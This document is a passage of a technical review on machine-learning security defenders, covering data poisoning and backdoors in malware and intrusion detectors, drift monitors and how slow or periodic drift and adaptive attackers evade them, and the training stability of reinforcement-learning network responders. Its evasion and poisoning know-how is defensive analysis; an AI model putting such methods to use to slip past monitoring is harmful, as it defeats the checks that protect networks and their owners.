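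The attacker disguised malicious Windows programs with material from benign ones, without changing what the programs did, then labelled them as benign and added them to the training data. The attacker didn't have the defender's model and used a substitute model to prepare the files.

| Disguise | Poisoned files (%) | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
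| No poisoning | 0 | 94.7 | 3.2 | 0.992 |
| Lightest | 2.85 | 86.0 | 0.9 | 0.992 |
| Heaviest | 6.73 | 93.1 | 2.0 | 0.992 |

The lightest disguise did the most damage with the fewest files. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly changed files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary. ROC-AUC hardly changed, so the detector still ranked files about as well as before. But the alarm threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 after retraining, and the false-positive rate fell along with recall. The stricter threshold probably caused much of the lost recall, and lowering it again could recover some of that loss. An owner who monitored only ROC-AUC would not have noticed that the share of missed malware had risen from 5.3% to 14.0%.

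Performance stayed stable when the same files entered the training data with the correct label, so label quality mattered more than the disguise.

As a defence, the team screened the training data with a filter made of three models, which examine a file's byte statistics, its content (such as text strings) and its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added only 1.4 percentage points. The filter kept 84.5% of clean data, so 1,550 of every 10,000 clean files would need manual review or go unused.

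A filter helps if it lowers the share of files that are poisoned. When 10% of arriving files are poisoned, that share falls to about 0.6% if the filter performs as it did on the heaviest disguise. It rises to 11.6% if the filter doesn't recognise the disguise at all, because the filter still removes clean files. The 95.6% figure is not a general level of protection, since it applies only to the heaviest disguise, which did less damage than the lightest.

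The experiment also used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. It is still unknown whether small doses would build up over many rounds in these pipelines, or whether fresh clean data would dilute them.

### Poisoned replay memory

Some detectors store examples from earlier training and mix them into every update. This *replay memory* helps prevent negative flips, but the detector also relearns anything harmful in it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tested what happens when an attacker can edit the stored examples. The detector learned eight classes of network traffic in four stages, and the attacker altered the memory after each stage.

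In one test, the attacker mislabelled every stored example, and accuracy fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%, which any operator would notice. The paper's "1% budget" for this test is the share of past traffic kept in memory, so the result doesn't mean that mislabelling 1% of the training data would ruin a detector.

The other test planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the detector accept any attack with a particular feature, in this case a pattern in the timing of network packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while 95% to 100% of the attacks with that pattern passed as benign. Accuracy is a poor measure here partly because about 77% of the traffic was benign. Macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare attacks count as much as benign traffic, was more sensitive, falling from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest memory and to 0.893 with the largest. But you couldn't tell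 from that drop that attacks with the timing pattern almost always get through.

The exact success rates are less certain. The paper estimated them by comparing the poisoned detector's errors with a clean detector's. Six of the nine estimates lie between 95% and 100%, but the other three are 150%, 199% and 220%. The excess over 100% came partly from counting earlier poisoned examples again and partly from ordinary differences between two trained models. All the results come from one dataset and one seed.

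The attacker also needed write access to the memory, which is far more than the ability to send traffic. An owner can guard against such tampering by comparing the stored examples with a protected copy, but this would not reveal poison that was already in the traffic when the system stored it.

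## Will a slow decline be noticed in time?

Retraining helps a declining detector only if its owner knows that it is declining. Instead of checking every verdict, the owner can run a *drift monitor*, a program that tracks one measurement over time and raises an alarm when it changes. The measurement may be the error rate on a labelled sample, or a signal that needs no labels, such as the detector's average confidence. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares a typical use of these alarms, retraining only when one is raised, with retraining on a fixed schedule. Too many alarms lead to unnecessary retraining, and a late alarm means that attacks get through in the meantime.

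### Scoring a drift alarm

Researchers score a monitor on data in which they know when the change happened. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, allow a fixed window after each change. The first alarm inside the window is a true detection, further alarms in the same window are repeats, and an alarm outside any window is false. Three common scores follow from these counts:

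- The *time between false alarms* is the average number of observations from one false alarm to the next.
- The *detection delay* is the average number of observations between a change and the first true alarm.
- The *missed-detection rate* is the share of changes that raise no alarm inside the window.

The delay covers only the changes the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses all the difficult ones can look fast. An older combined score therefore divides the time between false alarms by the delay, then multiplies by the share of changes caught. A monitor with a false alarm every 10,000 observations, a delay of 500 observations and 20% missed changes would score 10,000 / 500 × 0.8 = 16.

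The combined score also depends on which model is being monitored. On one stream, Iovine and colleagues gave three monitors the errors of a simple probabilistic classifier, and DDM came first with 29.6. When they used the errors of a decision tree instead, DDM came last with 1.1. They then tested ten monitors on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes but was also among the most prone to false alarms.

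In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) also found that gradual changes were the hardest to catch. They tested 14 monitors on seven real datasets with inserted changes, and made the gradual changes by mixing in more and more data of a new kind. They did not test drift in which all the data changes continuously, which is closer to a slow decline, so monitors may do worse on a slow decline than these results suggest.

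They also show that a monitor without labels can miss some changes. One that used only the inputs ranked first when they suddenly reordered the input features, but near the bottom when they changed the label of one class and left the inputs unchanged.

The most useful score for detecting slow decline is the slowest change that a monitor can catch. A tester measures this by repeating the experiment at many rates of change and recording how often an alarm comes in time.

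### The cumulative-sum rule

A simple monitor shows why slow changes are difficult. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Let x be the amount by which today's measurement exceeds its normal level, in units of its ordinary day-to-day standard deviation. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it every day:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

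The allowance k brings the total back toward zero while nothing is wrong, and not letting the total fall below zero stops a run of good days from hiding later bad ones. The limit h sets how high the total must rise before the monitor raises an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives k = 0.5 and h = 4 as common choices.

Suppose there is no noise and x grows by 0.01 a day. For the first 50 days x is no larger than k, so S stays at zero. S is 0.01 on day 51, 0.03 on day 52, and 0.01 × m(m + 1)/2 m days after day 50. It reaches 3.78 on day 77 and 4.06 on day 78, which triggers the alarm. By then x is only 0.78 standard deviations. A monitor that checked each day separately, with a limit of three standard deviations, would not raise an alarm until day 301.

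### When the reference moves too

This calculation uses a fixed normal level. Many measurements change for harmless reasons, so an owner may prefer to compare each day with the average of the previous 30. Those days are on average 15.5 days earlier, so the apparent shift rises to 15.5 × 0.01 = 0.155 and stays there. That is below k, so S stays at zero and never triggers an alarm, however large the true shift becomes.

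| Growth of x per day | Alarm with a fixed reference | x on that day | Alarm with a 30-day reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | day 14 | 1.40 | day 16 |
| 0.01 | day 78 | 0.78 | never |
| 0.001 | day 589 | 0.59 | never |

With the 30-day reference, the slowest growth that can raise an alarm is 0.5 / 15.5, or about 0.032 a day. The thief in the previous section exploited the same weakness by increasing a server's traffic by 10% a week.

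A fixed reference also has a drawback, because harmless drift builds up against it. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) therefore uses both a fixed and a moving reference to monitor quantum key distribution, a method of sharing secret keys by sending faint pulses of light. The moving reference cancels slow harmless drift but can miss an attack that grows slowly enough, which the fixed reference eventually catches. In a hardware test, however, a fixed reference recorded under different operating conditions caused false alarms in every monitor Chongder tried. An owner will sometimes have to renew the fixed reference, and should test the detector on labelled attacks first, because otherwise any decline so far becomes part of the new normal level.

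### The price of fewer false alarms

Real measurements are noisy, so S sometimes exceeds h by chance. A table from the statistics software company SAS gives the average times for k = 0.5 when the noise is bell-shaped and independent from day to day:

| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Delay after a jump of 1 standard deviation | Delay after a jump of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 days | 77 days |
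| 5 | 931 | 10.4 days | 142 days |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 days | 251 days |

Raising h from 4 to 6 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer and delays the alarm for the larger jump by only four days. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) describes this tradeoff as exponentially rarer false alarms for a linear increase in delay. The tradeoff is worse for the smaller jump, where the delay more than triples. A jump of 0.25 is below k, so S tends to fall back toward zero, and only a chance run of high days can push it over the limit.

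Bourazas gives an approximation that covers both columns:

average days to an alarm ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / (2q²), where q = k − shift and b = 2q(h + 1.166).

For the apparent shift of 0.155 in the example, it gives about 130 days. With noise, the 30-day reference would therefore raise an alarm about every 130 days instead of every 335, and staff could easily mistake these for false alarms. This estimate ignores the noise in the 30-day average itself. A smaller k would help. With k = 0.1, h has to rise to about 9.9 to keep false alarms 300 days apart, and without noise the alarm would come around day 200, when the true shift would be two standard deviations.

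Better software can't entirely remove the trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains a classical lower limit on the delay. If each observation supplies D units of evidence on average, and false alarms must be at least γ observations apart, the delay is at least about ln γ / D when γ is large. With bell-shaped noise, D is half the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the minimum delay. The owner can still make the shift larger relative to the noise by labelling more cases a day.

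The SAS figures also assume that days are independent, whereas an attack campaign can last for weeks. Bourazas shows that a monitor designed to go 200 days between false alarms goes only 38 if the correlation between successive days is 0.5. Counting false alarms on your own data from a quiet period is therefore safer than relying on a table.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms from five monitors over 30 simulated days of census data without drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, which compares histograms and is widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records a day it raised one on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. Another monitor, MMD, gave hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes. *What Changed?* (2026) looked for settings at which monitors gave no false alarms on unchanging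 data. Two monitors had no such setting among those tried. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the cumulative-sum rule, had one, but at that setting it missed every change in one of the test streams.

### The boiling frog threshold

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) directly measured the slowest detectable drift, using four simulated robots trained to move by reinforcement learning. For each robot, a neural network called a world model predicted the next sensor readings, and the monitors tracked its squared prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. Hong tested 16 growth rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step.

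The monitors fell into three families. One compared a running average of the prediction error with its normal level, another tracked the error's variance, and the third checked for individual errors above a high percentile of the normal ones. Hong ran 80 episodes per condition, eight for each of ten seeds.

Detection rose from almost 0% to almost 100% of episodes over a narrow range of drift rates. All three families showed this sharp threshold, but its position depended on the robot and on the monitor's settings. For the HalfCheetah robot, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004. A larger world model predicted more accurately but didn't lower the threshold, because the monitor measures each error relative to the normal spread of errors, which also shrinks. For the Walker2d robot, monitors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, so some of the apparent detections were due to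 chance.

Hong also tried the cumulative-sum rule, which gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases, and concludes that it doesn't suit this kind of signal. Prediction errors at neighbouring steps are probably correlated, and Bourazas's figures show how much that can increase false alarms. Hong doesn't report testing the rule with its alarm threshold, h, reset using drift-free runs, so Hong's conclusion may be too strong.

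### The survival gap

An alarm is of little use if the damage has already happened. Hong measures this with the *survival gap*:

survival gap = time of collapse − time of detection.

The gap is the time left to react, and it is negative when the alarm came too late. The one-legged robot Hopper did worst. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell over an average of about 25 steps after the drift began, and no monitor raised an alarm. Hong says this is because the monitors needed about 50 steps of drifted data.

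Hopper is a fragile test case, since about half its runs ended in a fall even with almost no drift. The drift rate of 0.05 is also well above the threshold of 0.007 to 0.012 that Hong reports for Hopper. Faster drift leaves the monitor less time to detect it, so the chance of detection on Hopper can't simply rise with the drift rate.

These results come from robotics, so the thresholds and step counts don't apply to a malware detector. The method still works for security, where it would mean testing many rates of drift and comparing when the alarm goes off with when the harm occurs. A security detector has no obvious equivalent of a robot falling over, so its owner has to define collapse, for instance as recall below 90%.

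The detector from the start of this report begins with 99% recall, loses 0.2 percentage points a week, and drops below 90% in week 46. If the owner tests it on 100 new labelled attacks every week, the standard deviation of measured recall is about one point, so x, the shortfall from 99%, grows by 0.2 a week. Without noise, the cumulative-sum rule with k = 0.5 and h = 4 raises an alarm in week 9, when recall is 97.2%, and the survival gap is 37 weeks. If reliable labels take a year to arrive, as they can with antivirus verdicts, the alarm comes in week 61 and the gap is −15 weeks.

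The survival gap leaves out harm done before the collapse. Chongder therefore also measures how much secret key a link produces between the start of an attack and the first alarm. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) counts the vehicles that an attack on traffic signals holds up before it is detected. In that study, weaker attacks lasted longer but did less total harm.

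That result doesn't hold for every monitor. If daily harm is proportional to the shift, the SAS figures for h = 4 give a total of 8.4 units for the jump of one standard deviation and about 19 (77 × 0.25) for the jump of 0.25, so the smaller attack does more than twice the harm. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses the threshold by weighing the expected damage during the delay against the cost of false alarms.

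### Is periodic drift undetectable?

Hong also tested periodic drift, which swings back and forth around zero, and no monitor detected it at any strength. Hong concludes that monitors based on prediction error cannot detect such drift because the positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle.

The comparison with steady drift is not a fair one. For a rate parameter ε, the two drifts after t steps are

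linear drift = ε × t, periodic drift = ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t).

Over 700 steps the linear drift reaches 700ε, while the periodic drift never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, the value Hong uses to illustrate the blindness, the linear drift reaches 7 and the periodic drift stays within 0.01. The square of the periodic drift is then at most 0.0001, while the world model's normal squared error on HalfCheetah is 0.163. A monitor would be unlikely to notice a disturbance that small, whatever its shape. A linear drift that ended at 0.01 would need a rate of about 0.000014, a seventh of the slowest rate in the study.

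The proposed cancellation also fails for squared errors. Squaring makes negative deviations positive, so the squared periodic drift averages half its peak value over a full cycle, not zero.

The strongest periodic drift, with ε = 0.5, gives a better test. It is as large as a linear drift of 0.0007 per step becomes by the end, and for three of the four robots that rate falls within the range of reported thresholds. Some monitors could therefore detect linear drift of that size but missed the periodic drift, which may be harder for them to detect even at the same size. This may be because the world model starts each prediction from readings that have already drifted, so a slowly changing offset appears in both the prediction and the next reading and mostly cancels.

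Other work shows that periodic drift is detectable in principle, but whether a monitor catches it depends on the windows it uses. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove that a monitor comparing two neighbouring windows of equal length misses periodic drift when each window covers a whole number of cycles, because both windows then contain the same mixture of data. In one of their tests, a monitor missed periodic drift with a fixed reference of 100 samples but caught it with a reference of 150. Running several monitors with different windows helps, because drift then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

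Chongder's monitor also detected a periodic attack, in which the simulated attacker made a random number generator swing slightly around an even split of zeros and ones. The monitor raised an alarm on 57% of the affected links, while the comparison methods detected almost none of these attacks. Watching the spread of a measurement can also help. In an example by Bourazas, doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean cuts the average time to a cumulative-sum alarm from 200 observations to about 15.

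An owner may not want a monitor to flag certain cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. A monitor with one-day windows flagged the weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. Office networks have a similar weekly cycle, so one-week windows are a sensible starting point, although an attack that followed the same cycle could go undetected.

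### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows about a drift monitor can try to stay below its threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets a hidden attacker do more harm. It suggests changing the threshold at random from one period to the next, so that an attacker cannot rely on a single setting.

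Some monitors judge individual files instead of a daily average. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on two of them, CADE and Transcendent, each paired with a neural malware classifier. In most tests, the monitor sent analysts the 500 most unusual files out of a month's total of about 4,100 Android apps or 6,200 Windows programs. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified a malicious file as benign and the file looked familiar enough to stay off the analysts' list.

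Larger changes to a file generally made it easier to fool the classifier alone, but they could make an attack on the classifier and CADE together less successful, because the altered files no longer looked like anything in the training data. Similarly, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way CADE's network separates files to reconstruct them. Transcendent reacted differently to some of the same attacks, so a good result with one monitor doesn't show that another is safe.

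Many attacks still got past both the classifier and the monitor. But testing the classifier alone can overstate how much an attacker gains from a heavier disguise, so an owner who uses both should count the malicious files that get past both. The experiments covered one later month for each type of file, so they don't show whether an attacker could gradually shift the monitor over many updates.

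## How stable is the training of a defender that learns to act?

A responder's policy changes constantly during training. Researchers save copies of it, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals and test each one on a set of episodes. The average reward of the final policy is a poor predictor of the result of another training run. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, the resulting policies differed by up to 126.7 points.

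The final average is also a poor predictor of how the next checkpoint of the same run will perform. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) trained simulated robots with TD3, a leading method at the time, and tested them every 1,000 steps. On a pendulum-balancing task, TD3 found policies with the maximum score, but a later checkpoint could perform very badly. They explain that a small change in a neural network's weights can greatly change its output. Published training curves often don't show such drops because researchers plot a moving average over several checkpoints.

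### Measures of reliability

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed seven measures for these problems. Three of them measure *dispersion*, the ordinary spread of results, with the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The other four measure *risk* with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases:

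CVaR(α) = average of X over the cases where X is at or below its α-quantile.

With α = 0.05, this is the average of the worst 5%. One of the risk measures uses the *drawdown*, the fall from the best score so far to the current score.

| Measure | Calculation | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersion across time | IQR of the changes between successive checkpoints, in a sliding window | Unsteady progress within a run |
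| Short-term risk | CVaR of the same changes | Sudden drops |
| Long-term risk | CVaR of the drawdown | Large losses, whether sudden or gradual |
| Dispersion across runs | IQR of different runs' smoothed scores at the same stage | Dependence on the seed |
| Risk across runs | CVaR of the runs' final scores | How bad an unlucky run can be |
| Dispersion across repeated tests | IQR of one fixed policy's scores | Unpredictable results after training |
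| Risk across repeated tests | CVaR of the same scores | Very bad episodes after training |

Suppose a responder's checkpoints score −300, −200, −150, −400 and −160. The score falls by 250 points between the third and fourth checkpoints, which is also the drawdown at the fourth. The run still looks successful if judged by its last score, which is 10 points below the best. The table compares this run with two others.

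| Checkpoint scores | IQR of changes | Worst change | Largest drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −300, −200, −150, −400, −160 | 160 | −250 | 250 |
| −300, −265, −230, −195, −160 | 0 | +35 | 0 |
| −150, −190, −230, −270, −310 | 0 | −40 | 160 |

There are so few checkpoints that the CVaR over the worst quarter of changes is just the worst change, and the CVaR over the worst fifth of checkpoints is just the largest drawdown. The first two runs have the same starting and final scores, but only the second improves steadily. The third gets worse by the same small amount each time, so its dispersion is zero. The long-term risk measure best reveals this kind of slow decline.

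Long-term risk also depends on how often researchers test the policy. If they had tested only the first, third and fifth checkpoints of the first run, the largest drawdown would have been 10. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing long-term risk only between experiments with the same testing frequency. They also divide their measures by the range of scores, because methods with a larger range tend to vary more.

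The reliability measures were tested on methods for controlling simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task. Two of these methods, TD3 and SAC, had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable in repeated tests of a fixed policy, even though they had the best median scores. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. A method can therefore train reliably and still produce an unreliable policy, and a high median score doesn't guarantee that either the training or the policy is reliable.

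One way to limit sudden drops in performance is to keep the old policy until a new one has proved better. Tessler and colleagues compared the old and new policies at intervals, using ten test episodes for each, and switched only if a statistical test gave enough confidence in the improvement. This made individual runs steadier on all the robot tasks. The comparison needs extra episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but not on a working network.

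### How averages hide failed runs

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They used PPO, one of the most common methods for training responders, and SAC. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell-shaped distribution. Some had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that failed. On one pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean.

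Suppose a team trains 20 responders, of which 17 score −150 and three score −900. The mean is about −263, which is far from every score. The standard error is only 61 because it measures how precisely the team knows the mean, and it shrinks with more runs. One standard deviation around the mean covers roughly −537 to +12. If zero is a perfect score, that range includes impossible scores above zero and leaves out all three failures. The interquartile range is zero because the middle half of the scores are all −150.

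Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of scores the task allows. In the example, that distance is 750 points. Chan and colleagues' risk measure would also reveal the failures, since the worst 10% of runs average −900. But with only 20 runs, either figure depends on one or two responders at each end and could change a lot if the team repeated the experiment.

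### Sparse and dense rewards

The choice of reward can affect how steadily a responder learns. A *dense* reward changes at almost every step, for instance with the number of machines the attacker controls. A *sparse* reward depends on only one or two conditions, such as whether the whole network is clean. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but they build in the designer's guesses about how much one machine or action matters compared with another.

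Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared the two types in Yawning Titan, a simulator they set up as a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The attacker enters at one fixed machine and spreads along the chain. It attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds. The responder can scan the network or restore a machine, and in some tests it can also place a decoy. They trained responders with PPO on 25 seeds per setting and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They tried three rewards:

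- **Sparse positive:** +1 for each step with no compromised machine.
- **Sparse negative:** −1 for each step with every machine compromised.
- **Dense:** −1 per compromised machine per step.

Responders trained on different rewards were compared by the average number of compromised machines per step. The count includes machines that the responder restores before the step ends. The table shows the results for 50 machines without decoys.

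| First to act in each step | Training reward | Compromised machines | Dispersion across time (×1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0 |
| Attacker | Sparse negative | 19.72 | 0 |
| Attacker | Dense | 7.68 | 14.97 |
| Responder | Sparse positive | 12.68 | 0.02 |
| Responder | Sparse negative | 26.48 | 0 |
| Responder | Dense | 8.30 | 12.10 |

The best possible result is 0.90, because the attacker compromises a machine in 90% of steps. The sparse positive reward reached it when the attacker acted first. The sparse negative reward gave equally steady training but by far the worst responders, because an attacker rarely controls all 50 machines and the responder therefore receives almost no penalties to learn from. Low dispersion can thus mean that a responder has settled on a poor policy.

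The sparse positive reward also did worse than the dense one when the responder acted first in networks of ten or more machines. Because the attacker acted second, a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker happened to rest, so the responder seldom earned a point. Once the responder could place decoys, which block an attack in advance, the average number of compromised machines in the 50-machine network fell to 1.36 with the sparse reward, compared with 8.42 with the dense one.

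Some of the difference in dispersion may come from the scale of the rewards. With 50 machines, the dense reward can change by 50 points between steps, while either sparse reward can change by only one. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing dispersion by the range of scores, but the paper's definition doesn't do this. The definition also uses the average of the 25 training curves, which smooths out the ups and downs of individual runs.

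The larger 2026 study by Bates and colleagues measured each run's dispersion before averaging. It added a sparse reward that combined a bonus for a clean network with a penalty for a fully compromised one, and a dense reward with extra penalties for actions. It also tested a random order of moves, which let the attacker act twice in a row. With decoys, the average number of compromised machines per step across all network sizes and orders of play was lowest for the combined sparse reward, at 2.00. It was 2.69 for the sparse positive reward, about 6.2 for each of the two dense rewards, and 10.29 for the sparse negative reward. Dispersion across time was more than 20 times higher for the dense rewards than for the sparse ones.

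There is less evidence that sparse rewards make results more consistent across seeds. The paper's measure subtracts the mean from each run's score and divides by σ before taking the interquartile range. If σ is the standard deviation of the same runs, as the formula suggests, the division removes the size of the spread, so runs 100 points apart could get the same value as runs one point apart. Even on this measure, the sparse positive and simple dense rewards tied at 0.12, and the combined sparse reward was slightly worse at 0.19.

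It is more informative to compare the average run with the best one and to count how many runs found an optimal policy. These are the results for 50 machines with decoys:

| First to act | Training reward | Compromised machines, average run | Best run | Optimal runs out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Combined sparse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 25 |
| Attacker | Dense | 12.53 | 1.89 | 0 |
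| Responder | Combined sparse | 0.81 | 0 | 24 |
| Responder | Dense | 8.42 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Random | Combined sparse | 18.04 | 0.94 | Not counted |
| Random | Dense | 32.39 | 27.67 | Not counted |

With a fixed order of play, nearly every seed found an optimal policy under the combined sparse reward. With a random order, which is closer to a real attack, the best run had fewer than one compromised machine per step, but the average run had 18. Publishing only the best run would give a very misleading picture of what the training method usually produces.

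### The same reward with different behaviour

Bates and colleagues also trained responders in MiniCAGE, a faster version of an earlier CAGE challenge. Its network has 13 machines divided between ordinary users, the enterprise and operations. The attacker takes the shortest route to an operational server and tries to sabotage it. The responder receives the sparse positive reward for steps in which the attacker gets no further than its foothold among the user machines. The sparse negative reward penalises only sabotage, and the combined reward uses both. The default is the challenge's own dense reward. The last four columns show averages per 100-step episode, and "privileged access" means the attacker has gained administrator-level control.

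| Training reward | Compromised machines per step | Same, worst 5% | Acts of sabotage | Privileged access, server | Privileged access, enterprise machines | Restores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 66 |
| Combined sparse | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 | 75 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 29 |
| Default dense | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 86 |

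The sparse negative reward, which penalised only sabotage, led to the most sabotage. Training with it was also the steadiest, with a dispersion across time of 0.05 on the scale used above, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for the other rewards.

With the sparse positive reward, the responder mostly confined the attacker to user machines, which have the fewest privileges. With the default reward, the attacker often controlled enterprise machines but almost never sabotaged the server. Bates and colleagues prefer the first result, arguing that sacrificing enterprise machines would be untenable in practice. An owner for whom one act of sabotage is a disaster might disagree, especially since the sparse positive reward did worse in the worst 5% of cases. The paper's general conclusion that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies therefore holds better in Yawning Titan than in MiniCAGE. Bates and colleagues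 suggest that further tuning might reduce the sabotage.

The average reward can hide such differences. Responders trained on the combined sparse reward allowed about 85 times as many acts of sabotage as those trained on the challenge's default reward, yet the two groups scored almost the same on the default reward, averaging −1.01 and −0.99 per step respectively.

The paper also reports that sparse rewards lead to less frequent use of disruptive actions. This holds in MiniCAGE, where the default reward led to the most restores, but not in Yawning Titan when the attacker acted first. There, responders trained on the sparse positive or combined reward restored a machine in every one of the 100 steps. They still got the best possible score because it is based on the number of compromised machines and doesn't include disruption to users.

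Behaviour can also change between checkpoints of a single run. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied methods that prefer the action with the highest estimated value. They found that the preferred action changed in a large fraction of situations within a few updates. These changes may be partly useful, since they make the program try new actions during training, and they may be harmless when two actions are almost equally good. The typical example in the paper was Atari games, so the rate for responders could be different.

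A responder's developers could detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of recorded network situations and counting how often the preferred action differs between checkpoints. This is like counting flips after a detector update, except that the correct action may be unknown. Counting particular actions, such as restores or isolations, would show whether the change affects users.

### How often studies omit variation

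McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, looking for 11 methodological pitfalls, and found an average of 5.8 per paper. The most common was failing to show that the policy had *converged*, or stabilized, before training stopped.

| Pitfall | Not addressed | Partly addressed | Adequately addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation between training runs | 38 papers (57.6%) | 6 (9.1%) | 22 (33.3%) |
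| Convergence | 28 papers (42.4%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |

Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of the ratings. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. Only seven of the papers deal with autonomous network defence, and the review left out systems with several learning agents, such as those built for CAGE Challenge 4. The review also assesses only what papers report, so a responder may train steadily even if its paper doesn't show this.

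The review's case study shows why both omissions matter. The team trained 20 agents in MiniCAGE with each of four PPO settings. One was the default, and each of the others changed either the learning rate, the weight given to future rewards, or the limit on how far each update can change the policy. After 2.5 million steps, the agents with the default settings and those with the changed limit had levelled off. The other two groups varied more and were still improving, so comparing all four at that point would mix finished policies with unfinished ones.

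After 500,000 steps, the changed learning rate had a lower average, but an agent at the upper edge of its 95% confidence interval would have made that setting look second best. Even confidence intervals understate how much individual agents differ, for the reason Tanaka and Mahmood give. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, almost two thirds of 20 agents lie outside the 95% interval for their mean. McFadden and colleagues recommend doing at least five training runs, preferably 20 or 50, and also reporting the IQR and CVaR.

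### Learning inside the network

In a simulator, a bad checkpoint wastes only computing time, and the team can delete it. But if a responder learns on the network it protects, each version of the policy controls real machines until the next update. In the five-checkpoint example, the policy that scored −400 would have controlled those machines.

*Deployment efficiency* counts how many different policies a method deploys while it learns. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) introduced this measure and distinguished it from the amount of data collected. A team that deploys I policies and collects B observations with each has I deployments but I × B observations. On standard robot tasks, SAC uses half a million to a million deployments. The paper's method needed five to ten, because it learned as much as possible from each batch before changing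 the policy. Fewer deployments give the team more time to check each policy, but a bad one stays in use longer.

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) applied the idea of learning from fewer real interactions to network defence. Simulators leave out login delays, failed actions and normal user traffic, and they cite an earlier test in which policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time when moved to an emulated network. They therefore trained a responder directly on an emulated network of eight machines with real software, scripted users and a scripted attacker. They call this an operational network but state that it is not a production network with real users and attackers.

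Their system, FOE-Dreamer, repeats a cycle:

1. The current policy defends eight copies of the network for one episode each, which takes about eight minutes.
2. The system uses the recorded data to improve its world model, which here predicts how the network will respond to an action.
3. The policy practises on episodes that the world model generates, without touching the network.

The world model separates the effects of the responder's actions from ordinary user activity. An *opponent model* learns to predict the attacker's next action and target. Training lasted three days and used five seeds. The tests used a cautious attacker, who withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, and an opportunistic one, who often carries on. The table gives the average reward per episode and its standard deviation across seeds. Rainbow and IQN learned directly from the network, without a world model.

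| Responder | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 ± 7 | −38 ± 5 |
| Without separate user activity | −62 ± 12 | −48 ± 11 |
| Without separate user activity or opponent model | −78 ± 16 | −58 ± 14 |
| Rainbow | −102 ± 20 | −76 ± 17 |
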